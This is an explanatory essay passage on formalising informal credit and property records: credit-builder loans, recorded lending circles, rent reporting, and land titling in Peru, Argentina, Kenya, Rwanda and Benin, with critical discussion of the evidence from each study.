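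The random assignment allows a rough check on whether the loan itself raised scores. The easier offer led 18 more people in every 100 to borrow. If the loan had raised each borrower's score by 11 points, the whole group's average would have risen by about 2 points. The trial found a fall of 1.9 points, which favours selection as the explanation. But the standard error was 2.7, so a rise of 2 points is still possible. The trial is therefore weaker evidence against a real effect than Burke and colleagues suggest when they call their result a "precisely estimated zero".

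If Burke and colleagues are right about selection, the decision to take the loan is valuable evidence. A borrower with a new job knows about it months before it affects her credit file, and signing up for the loan puts a trace of that knowledge on record. Other lenders can't use this evidence because the bureaus list her loan as an ordinary one, and lenders often treat a new loan of that kind as a sign of rising risk. Burke and colleagues therefore propose that bureaus list credit-builder loans as a separate category, as they already distinguish secured credit cards from unsecured ones.

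A separate category for credit-builder loans might work less well once people knew about it. If lenders started rewarding anyone who had taken one, people whose finances were not improving could send the same signal by taking a loan for $48. Burke and colleagues consider this kind of change in demand the biggest open question about how far their results apply elsewhere. A completed loan might still be informative, because so many borrowers pay late.

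### Savings circles without records

A credit-builder loan has people make new payments so that a credit bureau will record them. Many immigrants already make regular payments that no one reports to a bureau, through rotating savings and credit associations. Each member of these groups pays in a fixed sum every month, and members take turns collecting the whole pot. Such a group is called a *tanda* in Mexico, a *hui* in China and an *esusu* in West Africa.

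*Meet People Where They Are* (Akana, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia paper, gives the example of Alice, who needs $2,000 soon. She recruits four people with similar needs, and each of the five agrees to pay in $400 a month for five months. Alice takes the first pot because she is the organizer, and the others draw lots for the order of the remaining four.

| Member | Month of payout | Paid in by then | Still to pay after the payout |
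|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | $400 | $1,600 |
| Clara | 2 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Desmond | 3 | $1,200 | $800 |
| Bernard | 4 | $1,600 | $400 |
| Elsa | 5 | $2,000 | $0 |

Alice has in effect borrowed $1,600 without interest, while Elsa has only saved. Nobody checked a credit score, and there may be no written agreement, so the others have little legal protection if Alice stops paying after the first month.

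Members of a lending circle rely on knowing one another, and are usually relatives, friends or neighbours. Someone who defaults usually faces gossip and ostracism, and can lose her friends and find that no other group will admit her. An anthropologist who studied a group in southern California in the 1970s also reported occasional violence. Researchers generally credit this social pressure for the low default rates that groups report. Unlike joint-liability borrowers, the members owe nothing to an outside lender.

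Informal lending circles work well for people with the right connections, but a member's reputation isn't known outside her community. A woman who has paid into tandas for twenty years may have an excellent reputation among her neighbours but no credit score, so a bank cannot tell her apart from someone who has never repaid anything.

### Mission Asset Fund's recorded circles

Mission Asset Fund (MAF) is a nonprofit that opened in 2007 in San Francisco's Mission District, where 44 percent of households had no credit history. Its Lending Circles program turns the tanda into a series of reported loans. Six to twelve people who want a similar sum apply to join a circle, and each must show identification and proof of income. MAF turns down anyone with a debt-to-income ratio of 50 percent or more. Members complete at least five short online lessons on money, then meet in person to agree on the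 amount and the order of payouts.

After that, software collects the contributions from members' bank accounts and pays out the pot. MAF charges no interest and reports each member's participation to the credit bureaus as a personal instalment loan for the full payout, lasting as long as the circle. In 2018 an average circle had nine members who each paid $109 a month, so each had a nine-month loan of $981 on file. The record is partly fictional, much like that of a credit-builder loan, because the member who collects the last pot never borrowed from the group, but it accurately shows that she paid $109 every month.

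By January 2019, MAF had arranged $10 million in loans for more than 10,000 people, and over 65 organizations in 18 states and the District of Columbia were running lending circles with it. MAF told Akana that since 2016, 16 percent of clients had missed a payment, 4 percent had fallen at least 30 days behind and 0.7 percent had defaulted. This record is far better than the St. Louis borrowers', although the average monthly payment in a circle was about twice as large. Automatic payments, the limit on existing debt and staff who contact anyone whose payment fails probably help. The two programs also serve different people, so the comparison doesn't show that the circles themselves make members more reliable.

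### Did the circles raise credit scores?

In an evaluation published by the Boston Fed, Belinda Reyes and Elías López compared circle members with similar Mission District residents who had not joined. The results look impressive.

| Outcome over about ten months | Circle members | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, if they had one at the start | up 19 points | down 16 points |
| Average debt, if they had a score at the start | down $2,483 | up $2,772 |
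| Share with no score | 29% to 9% | 31% to 27% |

The evaluation did not assign people to groups at random, and the groups were not comparable in several respects. Members who had a score started at an average of 614, compared with 684 in the comparison group. Low scores tend to rise and high scores to fall without any intervention, so some of the 35-point gap would probably have appeared anyway. The evaluation also counted only members who finished their circle, which leaves out those who quit or defaulted. The comparison group had 383 recruits, but the published changes cover only 138 of them, of whom 92 had a score at the start. The St. Louis results also suggest that people who sign up for a credit-building program may have credit that is already improving.

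The fall in the share of people without a score is more convincing, because a circle's nine months of reported payments directly give a bureau something to score. Reyes and López also found that the benefits were concentrated among people who started with no score or one below 580. Members who started above 620 were no more likely than the comparison group to gain 20 points or more. The St. Louis trial similarly found the largest benefit among people with little history of instalment credit.

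### Learning to be scored

The geographer Mark Kear spent a year and a half with nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, working for MAF as an unpaid consultant and joining circles run by its partner organizations. In *Governing Homo Subprimicus*, Kear (2015) describes members learning to play what he calls the credit score game. They learn what behaviour raises a score, which may have little to do with how they managed money before, and practise it.

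Kear thinks the circles serve several purposes, some of which conflict. Members gain a little influence over a calculation that lenders and bureaus had controlled, because the nonprofit can now supply favourable evidence on their behalf. The same evidence lets banks price the trust between neighbours and gives them a new market. Kear doubts that better-designed financial products can make it profitable to end poverty, and he is wary of programs that ask poor people to adapt to finance. MAF's director took a different view, telling Kear that he would rather help borrowers make better decisions than demonize lenders. An ethnography like Kear's can show how people learn to produce a record, but not how many of them became more likely to repay.

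The woman with twenty years of tandas is a difficult case for the distinction between manipulation and improvement. When she joins a recorded circle to get a score, she changes her record without becoming more reliable, which fits the definition of manipulation. But she was already reliable, so the new record makes the lender's estimate of her more accurate. Reliable people probably find it easier than others to make nine punctual payments in a row, so those payments deserve weight, unlike the extra text messages in the Nairobi experiment.

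### What the contract adds and removes

Formal circles have some advantages over tandas. MAF covers the loss if a member defaults, so Elsa can wait for the last pot without worrying that Alice will stop paying. People can also join without knowing the other members, which matters to recent arrivals and to people whose friends have no money to spare.

But members who were strangers when they signed up have less influence over one another. MAF treats the meeting before each circle as a partial substitute for the ties in a tanda. It believes from experience that people who have met in person are less likely to default, but no one has tested this. Some tanda members can't join a circle because they would need identification, proof of income and a bank account, although MAF helps people open an account.

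The penalty for not paying also changes. In a tanda, the people who decide how to handle a missed payment know whether Alice lost her job or bought a television. MAF's staff make a similar effort by asking a member who hasn't paid for a month to see a financial coach, who can help her refinance the loan or withdraw. But a payment that is 30 days late is also reported to the credit bureaus, and a lender in another state who sees the report won't know why she missed the payment. As Akana points out, a recorded circle is risky for people who default, because they get a bad mark that an ordinary tanda would not have given them. The mark may still be easier to live with than ostracism, and unlike gossip, it can be disputed if it is wrong.

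Recorded circles show little sign of having displaced informal arrangements. MAF reports that 57 percent of its clients save outside mainstream institutions, and that 42 percent share or exchange money with people outside their household, for instance by borrowing from friends. These figures don't show whether these habits became less common after people joined.

### Reporting rent

Rent is a larger regular payment than a lending-circle contribution or a credit-builder loan instalment, and tenants have to pay it anyway. Until recently, it reached a credit file mainly when a landlord sent an unpaid bill to a debt collector. Newer versions of the two main American credit scores, FICO and VantageScore, also take account of rent paid on time. *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, cites a survey in which 13 percent of renters had their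 rent reported in 2025.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial that the Urban Institute published in June 2025. *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters* (Harati, 2025) summarizes the results. One of the institute's partners was Esusu, a rent-reporting company that shares its name with West African savings groups. In 2021 and 2022, the researchers recruited 269 volunteers from among the tenants of six subsidized housing developments. Esusu reported only on-time rent payments, starting immediately for one group and four months later for the other.

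Rent reporting made tenants 12 percentage points more likely to have a credit score and also more likely to reach 601, the bottom of the "near-prime" range. GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must Have Amenity for Credit Conscious Renters* (2025) reports no significant effect on the chance of reaching a prime score of 661, although the sample was too small to detect a moderate effect. The trial was short and took place while pandemic aid was helping many tenants pay their rent. Even so, the result is more encouraging than the one from St. Louis. One likely reason is that tenants took on no new payment they could miss, and late rent was not reported.

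A record that omits late payments may still make a credit score more accurate, though it is less useful to a lender than a complete record. VantageScore (2025) studied more than 600,000 renters and found that adding on-time rent payments let its score identify 11 percent more defaults. The company sells the score and Esusu supplied the data, so both had an interest in the result.

Toh estimates who would gain if rent reporting became universal, using a 2024 Federal Reserve survey that asked people to rate their own credit. She assumes that renters who rated it fair or worse, or didn't know, have thin credit files or none, so her figures are upper limits. Those who had kept up with their rent could gain a lot, while those who had fallen behind would gain less and might lose if landlords also reported late payments.

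| Renters | Weak or no score, rent paid on time (%) | Weak or no score, behind on rent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 17 |
| With unmet credit needs | 48 | 31 |
| Without unmet credit needs | 40 | 9 |

People with unmet credit needs are those who had been refused credit, had wanted it but not applied, or had used lenders outside the mainstream, such as payday lenders. Compared with other renters, more of them could benefit from rent reporting, but more than three times as many could also be hurt by it.

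Rent reporting could also make it harder for some tenants to find housing. In *Even the Catch 22s Come with Catch 22s* (2024), the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income consumers, warned that many landlords will not rent to anyone with a record of paying late. It argues that rent reporting could help some better-off tenants get a score while leaving others homeless. Leaving out late payments, as the Urban Institute trial did, reduces this risk but does not remove it. Toh notes that a landlord who sees eleven months of rent on a report may guess what happened in the twelfth. That guess could easily be wrong, because some tenants pay for reporting monthly ($4.99 at one company) and a gap may only mean that they cancelled.

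## Land titles for squatters in Peru and Argentina

Rent reporting and recorded lending circles put people's payments on file. A land title records whose house it is, which the neighbours usually know already. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto argued in *The Mystery of Capital* (2000) that the lack of such records helps keep poor people poor.

In many fast-growing cities, families have built homes on land they occupied without permission. The World Bank put the value of property in Peru's informal settlements in the mid-1990s at about $20 billion. The owners could not use this property as collateral, which a lender may take if the borrower fails to repay. De Soto called it "dead capital". According to LandLinks, a website on land policy, he believed titles would let owners use this capital, mostly by giving them access to credit. A lender with good collateral can worry less about whether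 a borrower is honest or has steady work, so a title could replace much of the soft information that loan officers gather.

De Soto took informal knowledge seriously. He describes walking through rice fields in Bali with no idea where one farm ended and the next began, but a different dog barked each time he crossed a boundary. He advised Indonesian ministers to start by listening to the dogs, meaning that they should base legal titles on what communities already recognized. He blamed the state for making this hard. In Peru, getting legal permission to build a house on state land took 207 steps in 52 offices and almost seven years.

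A title leads to a loan only if the lender trusts that the register names the real owner, is willing to evict a family that stops paying, and expects that selling the house will more than cover the legal costs. The family also has to be willing to risk its home.

### Who lent against Peru's new titles

Between 1996 and 2003, a Peruvian government agency called COFOPRI gave titles to more than 1.2 million urban households, partly to improve access to credit. *Diferencias en el Acceso de las Mujeres al Micro Crédito* (Field and Torero, 2014) uses a survey from 2000 to compare neighbourhoods the agency had reached early with similar ones it reached later. Among households that knew of the Banco de Materiales, a state-backed lender for home building, those with a new title were about 10 percentage points more likely to get a loan from it.

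At the time, the Banco de Materiales was the only formal lender using the new titles in loan applications. In earlier work, Field and Torero had found that titles did not make private banks more likely to approve a loan. However, private lenders charged titled applicants lower interest, even when the lenders had not asked for collateral. This suggests that some lenders treated a title as a sign of reliability and did not plan to seize the house.

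The name on the title also mattered. The agency deliberately included women, and in its neighbourhoods the share of titled couples with the woman's name on the title rose from 40 to 65 percent. In households headed by women, a title in a woman's name was associated with more borrowing from the Banco de Materiales, and a title in a man's name with less. The difference arose mainly because women with their own title applied more often, not because the bank approved more of their applications.

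Of 70,725 Lima homes titled in 1998, 34 percent had owners who obtained some kind of financing, according to Calderón Cockburn's *The Mystery of Credit* (2002). This figure is more favourable to de Soto, but it has no comparison group, and the bank loans for home improvements came from only two lenders, the Banco de Materiales and a state housing company. The master's thesis *Effect of Land Titles on Access to Credit* reports that formal lenders in two Lima settlements did not require a title deed. In the countryside, Kerekes and Williamson (2010) found in *Propertyless in Peru, Even with a Government Land Title* that titles did not improve access to credit.

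Some people may have responded to the programme by occupying more land. Outside Lima, the number of titled homes rose by about 31,000 between 1998 and 1999, while the number of untitled homes rose by about 21,000. Calderón Cockburn takes the rise in untitled homes as a sign that land invasions continued. The count cannot show how many newcomers hoped for a title and how many just needed somewhere to live.

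### Work and building in Peru

Titles seem to have changed how Peruvian families spent their time. In Lima's settlements, according to the World Bank, another homeless family could seize a house left empty for even a day, and children often missed school to guard the home while their parents worked.

If guarding a house takes up that much time, a title should free some of it. Field (2007) tested this in *Entitled to Work* by comparing regions the programme had reached with regions it had not. Within each region, the paper also compared households that had weak property rights before the programme began with households that had stronger ones. Households with weak rights had more to gain from a title. If they worked more in the regions the programme had reached, and households with strong rights did not, the titles are the likely reason, because a local boom would probably have affected both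 groups.

Field found that titles substantially increased working hours. People moved from working at home to working outside it, and adults replaced some child labour. An early draft estimated that the probability of child labour fell by 28 percent. The method would be misleading if something other than titles, such as a new bus route to squatter districts, had helped only the households with weak rights.

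Families also improved their homes. In *Property Rights and Investment in Urban Slums*, Field (2005) compared households in the programme with two groups outside it, before and after the programme, and found that the rate of renovation rose by more than two thirds. Families paid for most of this work without credit, so Field attributes the increase to less fear of eviction.

The neighbours presumably knew whose house it was before the title arrived, but that knowledge did not protect an empty house from a stranger, so families had to stay at home to guard their houses.

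### A natural experiment in Buenos Aires

Governments rarely hand out titles at random, so titled and untitled families usually differ in other ways. *Property Rights for the Poor* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2010) studies a case in which some families received titles and others did not almost by accident.

In 1981 about 1,800 families organized through a Catholic chapel occupied wasteland in Quilmes, on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They divided it into regular plots to keep it from becoming a shantytown. They thought the state owned the land, but it was 13 tracts with different private owners. In 1984 the provincial congress passed a law to expropriate the land and give the squatters titles. The government offered the owners compensation in 1986. Eight accepted, and the families on their land received titles in 1989. Five went to court for more money. One of these cases ended in 1998, when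 the families on that tract received titles, and the other four were still in court when the study came out.

Whether a family had a title therefore depended on the decision of a former owner it had never met. The squatters took no part in the lawsuits, and the law excluded the value of their houses from the owners' compensation. The government offered similar amounts per square metre to the owners who accepted and those who sued. The owners who sued were more often groups of relatives, who may have found it harder to agree. The original squatters had about six years of schooling, whether the owner of their land had accepted or sued.

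Galiani and Schargrodsky surveyed the area in 2003 and sent architects to assess the houses. They had to leave out families who arrived after the owners' decisions in 1986, because newcomers might have known which plots were likely to get titles. To date each family's arrival, they asked where the original squatter was living when Diego Maradona scored his "Hand of God" goal in the 1986 World Cup, which they thought no Argentine could forget.

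| Outcome in 2003 | Families without a title | Estimated effect of a title |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with good walls | 50% | +20 points |
| Houses with a good roof | 32% | +15 points |
| Floor space | 67.6 m² | +8.3 m² |
| People in the household | 6.06 | −0.95 |
| Formal loan other than a mortgage | 9% | +1 point (not significant) |
| Informal loan from relatives, friends or neighbours | 41% | −6 points (not significant) |
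| Credit from a grocery store | 27% | +1 point (not significant) |
| Monthly household income | 375 pesos | −44 pesos (not significant) |

Houses with a title scored 37 percent higher in the architects' overall rating of appearance. Some of the original families had moved away, and titles may have affected who stayed, which could distort this comparison. But families who received titles in 1998 had left at about the same rate as untitled ones, and their houses scored higher by a similar margin. Cameron, Whitney and Winters (2015), in *The effects of land titling on the urban poor*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the original results, although they could not check how Galiani and Schargrodsky had built their variables from the questionnaires. They found that the improvements came mostly from households whose original squatter had at least finished primary school.

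Most of the difference in household size between titled and untitled families came from relatives outside the nuclear family, such as the household head's siblings and grandchildren. Families titled in 1989 also had fewer children afterwards. Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest that poor people rely on relatives and children as insurance, and that a secure house partly replaces that insurance. A household head without a title may also find it harder to turn relatives away.

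The evidence on schooling is weaker. In 2007 the children of untitled families were on average 1.95 years behind the grade expected for their age. For children in families titled in 1989, the delay was 0.69 years shorter, and about 53 percent of those aged 18 to 20 had finished secondary school, compared with 26 percent in untitled families. Families titled in 1998 showed no such gain. Galiani and Schargrodsky attribute this to family size, since parents who got titles early had fewer children and could spend more on each. But the estimates for secondary school completion and number of children are only marginally significant, and the gain in grades is not statistically significant when the two titled groups are combined.

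Only 4 percent of the families titled in 1989 had ever had a mortgage, and none of the untitled families had. Nearly every step in de Soto's argument was weak in this case. Families titled in 1998 could not yet legally mortgage their land, because the law barred transfers for ten years. Argentine lenders mostly required a formal job with good pay, which few of these families had. Lenders probably also doubted that a court would evict such a family, and the legal process could cost more than the plot was worth. Owners may also have been unwilling to risk their homes.

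Shopkeepers kept giving credit to customers they trusted, whether or not those customers had a title. Titles attracted few outside lenders, and there is no clear evidence that they displaced lending among people who knew one another.

### What the title added to neighbours' recognition

Titles brought too little credit to explain the better houses. Titled families were also no more likely to own a refrigerator, television or washing machine, so they were probably not just spending more because they felt richer. A title made it more worthwhile to put money into the house itself.

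The untitled families lived on their plots without paying rent, but they did not know whether the state would ever give them a title, or which member of the household would receive it. They could not legally sell, and they may have feared that new squatters would move in. Neighbours can confirm who lives on a plot and for how long, but they cannot settle any of these questions. Galiani and Schargrodsky could not tell how much of the effect of titles came from safety from eviction and how much from being able to sell the house or save through it.

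In Buenos Aires, unlike in Peru, titles had no clear effect on employment, perhaps because guarding the house was less of a burden there. If untitled families had taken in relatives as guards, many of the extra adults would probably have been men, but the share of men was lower in untitled households than in titled ones.

### The case for de Soto

Some evidence from other countries supports de Soto's claim that titles bring credit. *The Effect of a Land Titling Programme on Households’ Access to Credit* compared communities in Osasco, Brazil, and found that titled households used more credit and borrowed more from commercial banks. They relied less on loans from relatives, so formal credit seems to have replaced some informal credit there. Adults also worked more and children less, as in Peru. In rural Thailand, according to LandLinks, titles significantly improved farmers' access to credit,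 although larger-scale farmers were more likely to use their land as collateral.

De Soto's supporters can also object that Buenos Aires was a hard place to test his theory. The ten-year ban on transfers ended only in 1999 for the first families, and Argentina's banking system collapsed two years later, shortly before the survey. The result may reflect the ban and the crisis as much as any flaw in the theory. De Soto also called for a working system of property law, and handing out titles is only one part of that. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory harder to test, because supporters can always blame some missing part of the system when titles don't lead to credit.

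Titles may also be worth having even if they don't lead to credit. According to a 2002 assessment cited in *Housing Finance in Peru*, COFOPRI secured property, allowed inheritance, reduced conflicts and encouraged investment, as well as improving access to credit. Evidence from both countries supports the claim about investment.

More lending against homes would in any case have drawbacks as well as benefits, because a family that pledges its land can lose it. *Land Titling Improves Access to Microcredit in Cambodia* (2020) is critical of what happened once microlenders there accepted titles as collateral.

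### How titled homes become informal again

A title is accurate when the state issues it, but it can become outdated when the owner dies, separates or sells. In late 2010, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2016), in *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, returned to Quilmes, asked the occupants of 368 plots that had been eligible for titles who the "real" owner was, and compared the answers with the official records. On 232 plots the owner had not changed. The table shows what happened on the other 136.

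| Reason for the change of owner | Plots | Changes legally registered |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 72 | 10 |
| Divorce or separation | 23 | 6 |
| Other change within the family | 2 | 1 |
| Sale | 33 | 13 |
| Occupation by new squatters | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 30 |

Between 12 and 21 years after the state issued the titles, the legal owner of 106 plots (29 percent of the sample) was no longer the real owner. The share was higher for plots titled around 1990 (33 percent) than for those titled in 1998 (25 percent), because more of the earlier plots had changed owners. Families in both groups were about equally unlikely to register a change.

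It is surprising that so many of these families let their titles lapse after fighting for years to get them. The likely reason is cost. The average property was worth about $11,700. The value of a title is hard to estimate, but one local estate agent thought it added about 20 percent to the price of a house, or roughly $2,300. Registering an inheritance also cost about $2,300, which was more than five months' income for an average household. A legal sale cost $3,184, more than the title's estimated value, and a family might have to pay such fees again after the next death or separation.

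Galiani and Schargrodsky use a simple model to describe when a family should pay. Let $V$ be the value of a fully registered home, $c$ the cost of registering it, and $p$ the share of the home's benefits that the family enjoys without registration. $p$ starts at 1 and falls over time, as witnesses move away and papers get lost. The family registers when $p$ falls to

$$1-\frac{c}{V}$$

For an inheritance, this is $1 - 2{,}300/11{,}700$, or about 0.80. If the interest rate is 5 percent, the home provides benefits worth $585 a year, and paying the fee costs $115 a year in lost interest. It makes sense for the family to delay registering until being unregistered costs them more than $115 a year, a fifth of the home's benefits.

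In this model, informal knowledge is an easy substitute for the register. When a widow stays in the family home, her relatives and neighbours probably agree that it is hers, so $p$ stays close to 1. A buyer from outside has more reason to register because fewer people would back the claim. This is consistent with the figures, in which families failed to register 80 of the 97 changes within a family (82%), compared with 20 of the 33 sales (61%).

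Informal substitutes for registration work badly when relatives fall out. Griselda lived on a plot that the state had titled to her mother-in-law. After the older woman died, Griselda's husband could not afford to register the inheritance. The couple later separated because he was violent, but could not afford a divorce. When Galiani and Schargrodsky described the case, he was living in a room at the back of the plot and still sometimes hit her. She could neither evict him nor sell her share because the legal owner was dead.

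Lapsed titles also undermine de Soto's hopes for credit, because a bank that consults the register would find the wrong owner.

People who sell informally can prove possession with identity cards that show the address, children's school records, utility bills, receipts for building materials and signed witness statements. Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest that the state could adopt a cheaper system for poor areas. Argentine officials now check every competing claim before they register a new owner. Under the alternative, an office would file the documents for each transfer, and someone would examine them only when a buyer or court needed to know who owned the plot. That should be fairly easy in Quilmes, where a single law established who the first owners were and few homes have mortgages. Law students and paralegals could help keep fees down. But the files would stay accurate only if families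 reported each death, separation and sale, and the proposal remains untested there.

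## Registers of customary land in Africa and digital land records in India

In Quilmes each plot held one house and usually one family, so a title could describe it fairly well. Farmland in much of Africa is harder to record because several people often hold different rights to the same field. Much of this land is held under customary tenure, in which rights depend on community recognition and local rules, not on a state register. In rural West Africa, village chiefs, councils of elders and land chiefs allocate land and enforce these rules, as Goldstein, Houngbedji and colleagues explain in *Formalizing Rural Land Rights in West Africa* (2015).

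### One field, four users

The table describes an invented field. The village regards Amadou as its owner.

| Person | Use of the field | Basis of the right | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amadou | Grows millet on most of it and decides who may use the rest | His grandfather cleared the land | $450 |
| Binta, his wife | Grows groundnuts in one corner | Her marriage | $150 |
| Moussa, a tenant | Farms a strip and gives Amadou a third of the crop | An agreement that an elder witnessed | $120 |
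| Issa, a herder | Grazes cattle on the stubble after the harvest | An old custom between his family and the village | $80 |

A register with one name per parcel would record the boundary and Amadou's name, which would help him if a neighbour ploughed over the line or a cousin claimed the land. It would leave out the other three people, who have secondary rights, meaning rights to use land that the village considers someone else's.

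The omission does no harm while everyone who deals with the field knows about these arrangements. But suppose a businessman from the city could make $600 a year from the whole field. The four users together get $800, so the field is worth more as it is. If the law recognizes only the register, though, the businessman needs only Amadou's signature. He could offer Amadou $500 a year, and both men would be better off, while the other three would lose $350 between them. If he could make $1,000 a year, the deal would raise the total value of the field, but Binta, Moussa and Issa would still lose their $350 unless Amadou chose to compensate them.

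Customary rules can be harsh too. Binta's right comes from her marriage, so it may end when Amadou dies. Her neighbours may agree that she has to leave the corner she has farmed for thirty years, even if they know exactly where it is. In Benin in 2006, only 27 percent of women who had ever been widowed said they had inherited anything from their husbands, according to *Certified to Stay?* (Botea, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). In most of the 71 villages surveyed for the paper in 2021, people knew of widows who had married a brother of their late husband, and saw this as a way for a widow to keep her access to land.

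### Kenya's register and the families it left out

Kenya was the first African country to try replacing customary tenure with registered private titles. The colonial Swynnerton Plan of 1954 proposed to combine each family's scattered strips into a single farm with a registered owner, who could then borrow against it and invest. The plan accepted that successful farmers would acquire more land and that others would end up with none.

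The theory behind such reforms, as Barrows and Roth describe it in *Land Tenure and Investment in African Agriculture*, was that communal tenure becomes inefficient once land is scarce and that individual freehold works better. They write that economists often treated this as proven. The legal scholar Nyamu-Musembi writes that four decades of reforms in Africa, starting in Kenya, failed to produce the expected gains. The idea had fallen out of favour by the early 1990s, before de Soto's work revived it.

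The register was also out of date almost as soon as it existed, according to a 1979 article by Coldham cited in *Time and title deeds in post-reform agrarian Kenya* (Haugerud and Mwangi, 2024). Many owners never collected their deeds or reported later changes, partly because of fees and slow procedures, much like the families in Quilmes.

The anthropologist Parker Shipton, whom Haugerud and Mwangi quote, gave another reason. Many of the deals farmers made fitted no official category, because the lines between a loan, a rental, a swap and a sale were blurred. For example, a man might let a friend use a field and later accept a goat from him, without either of them naming the arrangement. Shipton also warned that making a registered owner more secure usually makes someone else less secure, especially relatives who work the land but have little say over whether he sells or mortgages it.

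Haugerud and Mwangi follow one such case in Embu County, near Mount Kenya. Muthoni (a pseudonym) left her husband in the 1980s. She said her father promised her a title to more than ten acres of family land and helped her start a farm there. She planted coffee, a permanent crop, which suggests that her father considered her right to the land secure. He died before dividing his property, and a court appointed a male relative, Nyaga, to divide it. The register listed Nyaga as the owner, which was supposed to be temporary.

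In 1997 Muthoni was still confident that Nyaga would give her the title without pressure. More than two decades later she was still waiting, and her daughter called the land "a riddle with no answer". By then, population density in the area had risen from about 100 people per square kilometre to between 200 and 400, land had become expensive, and younger men in the family wanted larger shares.

Local custom already gave the men of Muthoni's family power over what a divorced sister could use, so the register did not create all of her difficulties. But her relatives know about her father's promise, whereas a buyer who checks the register will find only Nyaga's name. A few family histories cannot show how often this happens, but fewer than 10 percent of Kenyan women hold a land title, so many could lose land in this way.

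Kenya has begun to move its land register online. This may make it harder to issue two titles to the same parcel, a common kind of fraud, but copying Nyaga's name into a database will not settle Muthoni's claim.

### Rwanda's pilot and the marriage certificate

Rwanda tried a cheaper method half a century later, and its laws were meant to strengthen women's rights. In 2007 and 2008 a pilot mapped 14,908 parcels in four small administrative areas called cells. Briefly trained local people walked the boundaries with the owners and all the neighbours, and marked them on an aerial photograph. If nobody disputed a parcel, the neighbours signed a receipt. Officials copied the names of everyone with a claim, including women and children, into a book and displayed the entries for at least two weeks before registering them. The pilot cost about $9 to $11 per parcel, compared with $20 to $60 in earlier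 programmes that experts considered successful.

Ali, Deininger and Goldstein (2011), in *Environmental and Gender Impacts of Land Tenure Regularization in Africa*, compared households just inside the pilot cells with households just outside them about two and a half years later. They left out the urban cell because its sample was too small. In the three rural cells, registration made families about 10 percentage points more likely to build or maintain terraces and other protection against soil erosion, and the effect was 19 points in households headed by women. People were also 9 points more likely to know who would inherit their land. These are large effects for such a short time, although they depend on nothing else important having changed at the cell boundaries.

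The results for wives depended on whether they had a marriage certificate. A 1999 law protects the property of women in legally registered marriages, but not that of women in customary, religious or polygamous ones. About 76 percent of the couples had a certificate.

| Women living with a husband or partner | Effect of the pilot on documented land ownership |
|---|---|
| With a marriage certificate | about +9 percentage points |
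| Without one | −8 percentage points |

Ali and colleagues report in their text that women with certificates gained 17 points. But in their regression, 17 points is the difference between the two groups, and subtracting the 8-point loss leaves a gain of about 9 points.

The neighbours who signed the receipts would have known which women had farmed a parcel with their partners for years. The process could collect that knowledge, but it had no legal force without a marriage certificate, and many young couples reportedly could not afford a proper wedding. The register strengthened legally married women's informal rights by recording them, but it weakened the position of women whom the same neighbours might have considered equally married.

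Land sales and purchases fell under the pilot, although critics of titling had feared a wave of desperate sales. One possible reason is that the government had introduced a flat fee of 20,000 Rwandan francs for registering a transfer, which could exceed a quarter of the value of a small plot. The law also forbade people to subdivide farm parcels of one hectare or less, and the average parcel was 0.28 hectares. Families may have held back, or traded land without reporting it. A later World Bank study, cited by Haugerud and Mwangi, found that 87 percent of rural land transactions in Rwanda went unregistered, and many participants blamed the fees.

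### Benin, where villagers mapped the rights

Benin provides the strongest evidence because participating villages were chosen by public lottery. Of the 1,543 villages that heard about the programme, 1,235 applied and 576 met the conditions. From these eligible villages, 300 were drawn.

In each village a local land committee worked with the programme's staff. They listed everyone's claims, settled disputes in front of the neighbours, surveyed the fields and set cornerstones at the boundaries. They then recorded each parcel's links to its owners and users in those people's own words. The last step was a certificate, which an owner could later convert into a full title.

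Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 3,507 households in early 2011, just after the mapping and before families had received certificates. Families in the mapped villages had shifted towards long-term investments, such as trees and perennial cash crops. The estimated increase was 39 to 43 percent in the working paper and 23 to 43 percent in the published version, *Formalization without certification?* (Goldstein, Houngbedji and colleagues, 2018). Harvests had not improved. Planting a tree is also a traditional way to claim land in the region, so some people may have planted trees to strengthen their claims before the certificates came.

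Households headed by women left more of their land fallow, which restores the soil, and closed the gap with households headed by men. A fallow field looks abandoned, so leaving one is risky for anyone who feels insecure about their land. Women also moved some of their farming to less secure land outside the village, apparently to guard it, much as families in Lima stayed at home to guard their houses. Mapping a village's land therefore seems to have reduced the need to guard it.

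Botea and colleagues returned to the same households in 2015. Women whose husbands had died after the registration were 23 percent more likely to have stayed in the village than similar widows elsewhere. Women already widowed at registration were 15 percent more likely to have stayed. The effect was largest for women without a son living at home, and about as large as the protection that a son gave widows in the other villages. The study recorded whether a household stayed in its village, but not how much land the widow kept.

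Few of these women can have owed their security to a certificate, because by March 2015 the programme had delivered only 14,558 of an expected 65,175, or about 22 percent. Some owners could not afford the cost or lived too far from the town hall, and some microfinance banks and tax offices refused to recognize the document. Botea and colleagues instead credit new village land institutions with guaranteed places for women, and a change in how communities saw women's rights. Formal registration seems to have worked here largely by changing which land rights neighbours would recognize.

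### Recording local rights or replacing them

Local people helped to draw the boundaries in all three countries. Muthoni's father was an influential elder when officials divided the land in Embu. Consulting villagers is therefore not enough to preserve their rights, and much depends on which of their claims can be recorded and recognised in law. In Kenya, the entry for Muthoni's farm gave Nyaga's name and did not mention her father's promise. Rwanda's book had room for every claimant, but the law discounted the claims of wives without certificates.

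Benin had planned to record secondary rights on its maps, but according to Goldstein and colleagues, the work concentrated on ownership. The programme did design contract forms for secondary rights and pay for paralegals to help groups of women negotiate agreements. Binta or Moussa could have used such a form to put their rights in writing without claiming to own the field. There are no figures on how many people used the forms this way or on whether herders benefited.

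What a register records also depends on who speaks for the village. Elders tend to be landowners, who have little reason to mention a tenant's or a sister's claim. In Benin, only villages that supported women's right to inherit land were eligible for the programme, and those selected received training on women's rights as well as maps. The control villages had met the same condition, so the comparison is fair. But the benefits for widows might be smaller in villages that would have refused the condition, where widows probably most need protection.

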